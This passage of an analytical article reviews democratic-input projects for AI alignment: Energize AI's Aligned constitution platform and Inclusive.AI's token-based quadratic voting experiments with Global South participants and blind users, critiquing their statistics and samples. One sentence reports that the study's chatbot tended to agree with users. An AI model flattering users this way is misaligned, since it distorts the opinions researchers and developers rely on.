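The formula subtracts ten percentage points from a guideline's support, then closes part of the remaining gap to 1 in proportion to the guideline's general appeal. A guideline with 90% support and an appeal of 0.4 scores 0.88. So does one with 80% support and an appeal of 0.6, because its broader appeal makes up for its smaller majority.

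### What 93% support means

Shaotran and colleagues tested the platform with 680 participants, who produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with "93% overall support". The selection rules guarantee a high figure. If the 93% is the average share of "helpful" ratings, it could not have been below 80%, because the code rejected every guideline under that level. If it is the average final score, the minimum was about 81%. The share of all proposed guidelines that passed would be more informative.

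Some guidelines may also have passed by luck. If 60% of people would find a guideline helpful, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least four of the first five raters will, which is enough to meet the popularity condition. The requirement for general appeal would remove some of these, and guidelines with many ratings are much less likely to pass this way. Energize AI could have checked the result by showing the finished constitution to people who hadn't rated any of the proposals.

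The 680 people probably didn't represent the public either. Energize AI's code retrieves demographic information from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, which suggests that the company recruited at least some participants there. OpenAI had noticed that people recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI. The algorithm looks for agreement only across participants' viewpoints, so if few skeptics joined, a guideline could appeal to everyone in the test and still be unpopular outside it.

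An attendee at the demonstration day wondered whether the algorithm adjusted for minorities or culturally disadvantaged groups. Its code makes no such adjustment, so it protects a minority only if its members rate guidelines differently enough, and in large enough numbers, for the algorithm to detect a separate viewpoint. A small group with an unusual concern, such as blind users who want fuller descriptions of images, may have little effect on the result.

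Agreement is also harder to find on rules than on facts. Someone can check whether a Community Note is accurate, so when political opponents both find it helpful, that is some evidence that the note is good. But both sides may support a guideline either because it is a good compromise or because it is too vague to bother anyone. Almost everyone would support a rule that an assistant should be fair, but that rule wouldn't settle whether a model should adapt its answers on women's rights to the user's country. Recursive Public's youth group had strong shared views on parts of that question, so specific rules can win broad support. A platform like Aligned would be more useful if people rated a model's answers under each guideline as well as the guideline's wording.

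Energize AI seems to have moved on to other work. By May 2025, the company offered a scheduling assistant for professionals, according to *DOGE member Ethan Shaotran admits Harvard alma mater ‘hates me’* (General, 2025). Shaotran had left Harvard as a senior to join the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration team led by Elon Musk. Critics accused the team of bypassing democratic safeguards, and The Daily Dot's *He’s working on Elon Musk’s ‘plutocratic coup’* contrasted his job there with the Aligned paper's call for public oversight.

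## Voting with tokens: the Inclusive.AI experiments

Polis and Aligned protect minorities by looking for proposals that appeal to different sides. Inclusive.AI instead gave people tokens to spend on the options that mattered most to them. The team favors giving everyone the same number of tokens and using quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for an option takes more tokens than the last. Its experiments support equal tokens more strongly than they support quadratic voting.

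Tanusree Sharma led the project, with colleagues at the University of Illinois, Berkeley and Stanford. They wanted to involve people who are affected by AI companies' decisions but rarely consulted. *Inclusive.AI*, the report Sharma, Kwon and colleagues wrote for OpenAI, gives the example of Be My AI, a service that uses GPT-4 to describe pictures to blind people. The service stopped describing people in the pictures without consulting blind users, who protested.

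### From an image to a ballot

Participants first saw an image that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the prompt "a nurse helping a CEO". The prompt doesn't specify gender, but image models often make the nurse a woman and the CEO a man. A chatbot asked each participant whether they would want the image presented differently (yes, no or maybe), then asked follow-up questions about their answer. Participants then moved to a written group forum, where the team suggested topics for anyone unsure how to start.

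People gave the chatbot scattered opinions, but their replies to one another were more considered and conflicted more often. Sharma and colleagues think this may be because the chatbot tended to agree with users, a weakness similar to the deference of some AI moderators.

Many participants didn't mind the stereotype. Several from the Global South said that nearly all nurses in their countries were women, and an American wrote that the figure in the United States was 86%. Some participants from the Global South also thought the nurse and the CEO were standing too close together, an objection that a survey about gender would have missed.

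The vote was on four options:

- use the current model as it is
- use additional information about the user
- track users' preferences and apply them
- add specific flags or tags to requests

The team drew the three proposed changes from the discussions but left out participants' request for several images to choose from. Some participants had also worried that personalized images would invade their privacy or limit what they saw, yet two of the three changes relied on knowing more about the user.

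### Wallets, tokens and quadratic votes

The team ran the vote with tools from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that use software, usually on a blockchain, to apply their voting rules and keep their records. A blockchain is a record that many computers share, so that no single computer can change it undetected. DAO members usually vote with tokens, and voting power tends to concentrate among a few of them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research in which an average of 6.3% of members voted and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of the voting power.

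Participants in Inclusive.AI needed no experience with blockchain tools. They signed in by email, and a service called Web3Auth created a digital wallet for each of them, an account that can hold tokens and sign messages. The team's software put voting tokens in the wallet. When a participant voted, the wallet signed the vote and the website sent it to Snapshot, a service that many DAOs use to collect votes without blockchain fees. The signature showed which wallet cast the vote without revealing the person's name.

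The team compared weighted voting with quadratic voting. In weighted voting, which the team often calls "ranked" voting, each token is one vote, and people divide their tokens among the options as they like. In quadratic voting, casting n votes for an option takes n² tokens, so 4 tokens give 2 votes and 100 tokens give 10.

Suppose there are 45 voters. Nine hold 400 tokens each and the other 36 hold 25 each, so 20% of the voters have 80% of the tokens. If each voter puts all their tokens on one option, each of the nine casts 20 votes and each of the others casts 5, so a 16-to-1 advantage in tokens becomes a 4-to-1 advantage in votes. If the two groups back opposing options, they tie at 180 votes each. With weighted voting, the nine would win by 3,600 to 900.

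Quadratic voting also gives people more votes in total if they spread their tokens across several options. Someone with 100 tokens can cast 10 votes for one option or 5 for each of four options, for a total of 20. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes a related method, square-root voting, in which a person's total depends only on the number of tokens they hold, so spreading them doesn't increase it.

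The method is vulnerable to fake accounts. A voter who splits 400 tokens among 16 wallets can cast 80 votes for an option instead of 20. Sharma's team suggests checking biometrics or physical identity documents, which would make it harder to promise participants anonymity.

### The experiment

*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, March 2026) presents the full results. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions, which combined quadratic or weighted voting with either equal tokens or a 20/80 split, in which 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens. The first round had 102 people from Global South countries including Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind users in the United States.

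The team recruited through its own contacts, Facebook and direct messages, and accepted only people who already used generative AI. About 73% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and just over half used tools such as ChatGPT almost every day. The participants belonged to groups that AI companies often overlook, but they were probably more comfortable with the technology than most people in those groups.

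Reported sample sizes differ. The paper has 177 participants and the grant report has 183, because the second round has 75 people in the paper and 81 in the grant report. The project's web page, the University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, and a later funding proposal, Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI*, both give 235. A pilot with 56 people might account for most of the difference, but the numbers don't add up exactly. Despite having six fewer people, the paper repeats the grant report's age and gender percentages and its satisfaction scores to two decimal places, so the team apparently didn't recalculate them.

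### How much the vote changed

This table shows the average share of their tokens that people gave to each option:

| Group and voting method | People | Current model | User information | Track preferences | Flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 26 | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Global South, weighted, equal | 27 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
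| Global South, weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind users, quadratic, equal | 20 | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Blind users, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind users, weighted, equal | 18 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind users, weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

In the Global South round, people divided their tokens differently depending on the voting method, and a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the method had no effect (p = 0.02). The main difference was in support for using additional user information, which averaged 27% with weighted voting and 15% with quadratic voting. Some rows in the results add up to well under 100%, perhaps because people left tokens unspent, but scaling them to 100% leaves a similar gap.

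The result did not repeat among blind users, whose support for that option differed by only about two points between the methods (p = 0.37). Even in the Global South round, the effect was no longer significant once the team allowed for an interaction between voting method and token distribution (p = 0.11). In the same kind of analysis for the blind users, Sharma and colleagues write that token distribution "significantly affects" the vote at p = 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The simpler analysis gave p = 0.40.

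In the grant report, the team said that different voting rules "led to different winning outcomes". The table gives little support for this. Tracking preferences led in all four Global South groups, with 30% to 34%. Flags or tags led in three of the four groups of blind users, losing only in the weighted group with unequal tokens. That group had 18 people, so one person moving all their tokens from one option to another would shift both options' averages by more than five points. Keeping the current model came last or close to last in almost every group.

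The official winners may have differed from these averages, because the averages in the table count everyone equally, while the actual vote gave more weight to people with more tokens. In the groups with a 20/80 split, four or five people would have held 80% of the tokens and could have decided a weighted vote by themselves. The statistical tests covered only how each person divided their own tokens, so they can't show that an unequal distribution is harmless.

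### Whether quadratic voting felt more democratic

The team's main claim, made in its grant report, is that participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic combination. OpenAI summarized the finding as support for methods that "show how strongly people feel" and give everyone an equal say. But weighted voting also lets people show how strongly they feel, so the experiment can't establish whether this is what participants valued.

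After voting, participants rated the process on five-point scales. Those who had used quadratic voting rated the method 0.39 points fairer (p = 0.037), but scored the process lower on participatory democracy (−0.22, p = 0.044) and civil liberties (−0.20, p = 0.022). The last two measures came from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that compares how democratic countries are. Some of its measures are a poor fit for a vote on an image generator. For example, participants rated "judicial constraints on the executive", although the process had no judges.

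The survey covered 23 outcomes. Testing that many at the 0.05 level would produce about one significant result on average even if nothing had any effect, and the team tested both the voting method and the token distribution. A strict correction for 23 tests would require a p-value of about 0.002. None of the separate effects of quadratic voting, favorable or unfavorable, comes close to that.

People with equal tokens were much less worried that the distribution of voting power could lead to unexpected outcomes (−0.97 on the five-point scale, p < 0.001), and they scored the process higher for electoral democracy (+0.28, p = 0.001). Sharma and colleagues also report that equal tokens made the process feel more decisive (p < 0.001), but the coefficient they print is negative (−0.43), which would normally mean *less* decisive. They may have reversed the scale for this question, but they don't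 say so.

The best evidence for combining quadratic voting with equal tokens is that, when people rated how much they felt the voting method included their voice, the combination scored 0.62 points higher than the two separate effects would predict (p = 0.003). This doesn't show that the combination scored highest. If quadratic voting lowered the score by half a point when tokens were unequal, for example, most of the 0.62 would only offset that loss.

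Each participant also experienced only one condition, so nobody compared quadratic voting with anything else in the experiment. People may like a new method because it is interesting, and a process can feel fair while producing a poor decision. Participants gave an average of 6.14 out of 7 to the statement that their contributions would be used appropriately, although the grant did not commit OpenAI to anything. Some were more skeptical, including a blind participant who doubted that developers would "do the right thing" given commercial pressures and limited time.

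### Whether it protects minorities

In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues say that quadratic voting gave marginalized people in their study more influence "than under a traditional one-person-one-vote system". But the experiment compared it with weighted voting, which rewards strong preferences even more, and didn't test one-person-one-vote. For example, if ten people each put 100 tokens on option A and fifteen others each split 100 tokens equally between B and C, A wins under weighted voting with 1,000 votes to 750 for each of the others. Under quadratic voting, A gets 100 votes while B and C get about 106 each, so the committed minority loses.

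Quadratic voting can still help a minority compared with one person, one vote, especially when people vote on many issues and can save their tokens for the few that affect them most. The experiment had a single ballot, and blind users voted separately from people in the Global South. Neither group had to win over a sighted or Western majority.

Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite danger, that quadratic voting may give small groups more influence than their share of the population justifies. Whether this is a problem depends on the question. Blind users arguably should have more say over how an AI describes pictures to them, but a small group with intense views on other people's access to medical advice has a weaker claim. Sharma says in Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* that the aim is to balance majority rule with protecting minorities. A voting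 formula can't settle that balance by itself, because strong feelings and a real stake in the decision don't always go together.

The team planned to test plural quadratic voting, a variation that favors proposals with support from different kinds of people. This method would combine quadratic voting with something close to the bridging that Energize AI used. The team applied for funding through the crowdfunding site Gitcoin in November 2023.

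### A second test with political video

The team later used the platform for a more contentious subject, how an AI should describe political videos. For *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), Sharma, Potter and colleagues first interviewed ten journalists and other media professionals about it. They then showed 114 Americans GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed it with a chatbot and in groups, and had 48 hours to vote on how to improve the model.

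The journalists thought the description was factually accurate but left out the conflict and personal attacks that characterized the debate. The public cared more about clear facts, and the voting method again did not change the top choice. "Provide more specific facts" came first in all four conditions, with average shares of 43%, 33%, 39% and 40%, ahead of analyzing the speakers' emotions. Its lead shrank to two points with quadratic voting and unequal tokens.

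The new study also weakens the case for the recommended combination. Quadratic voting with equal tokens received the lowest average rating of the four voting processes (3.89), and quadratic voting with unequal tokens received the highest (4.17). The differences are small and each group had only 27 to 30 people, so the order may be due to chance. But participants with quadratic voting and equal tokens worried less about unexpected outcomes. The team says that quadratic voting strengthened people's sense of liberal democracy, whereas in the earlier experiment it was associated with slightly lower scores on that measure (p = 0.059). The only advantage that appears clearly in both studies is that equal tokens made people more confident about what the vote would lead to.

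### Who makes the developer comply

When a DAO votes to spend money it holds on a blockchain, software can make the payment automatically. OpenAI runs its models on its own computers, so a vote on Snapshot has no direct effect on them. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of research on the two technologies, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) object that Inclusive.AI and similar projects used the blockchain only as "a vehicle for voting". They are also unsure whether quadratic voting works well for governing AI.

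The objection to using a blockchain is fair, since an ordinary website could have collected the same votes and applied the same square-root weighting. A blockchain's main advantage is that it makes a result hard to alter afterward. That matters most when participants don't trust the organizer, and here the organizer was a university team with no stake in which option won.

Sharma's team proposes bringing the process closer to real products by adding a "Challenge this Response" button to ChatGPT and similar tools. A user who found an answer biased or harmful could press it, suggest an alternative, discuss the problem with others and vote on changes to the model. This would give people a concrete case to debate and show the company which kinds of answers repeatedly cause disputes. The company would have to agree to add the button, and could ignore the votes.

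Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants doubted whether their votes would change anything, and call for government guidelines and audits. A permanent public record would be more useful here, since an auditor could compare the recorded votes with what the company did.

Allen and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which a developer puts down a deposit and loses it unless it can prove that it trained the model as the voters decided. Methods for proving this are far from ready for the largest models. Until they are, a contract or a law could impose the same kind of penalty, with human auditors checking compliance. According to the survey, leading developers have little commercial reason to give up control unless regulators or competitors push them.
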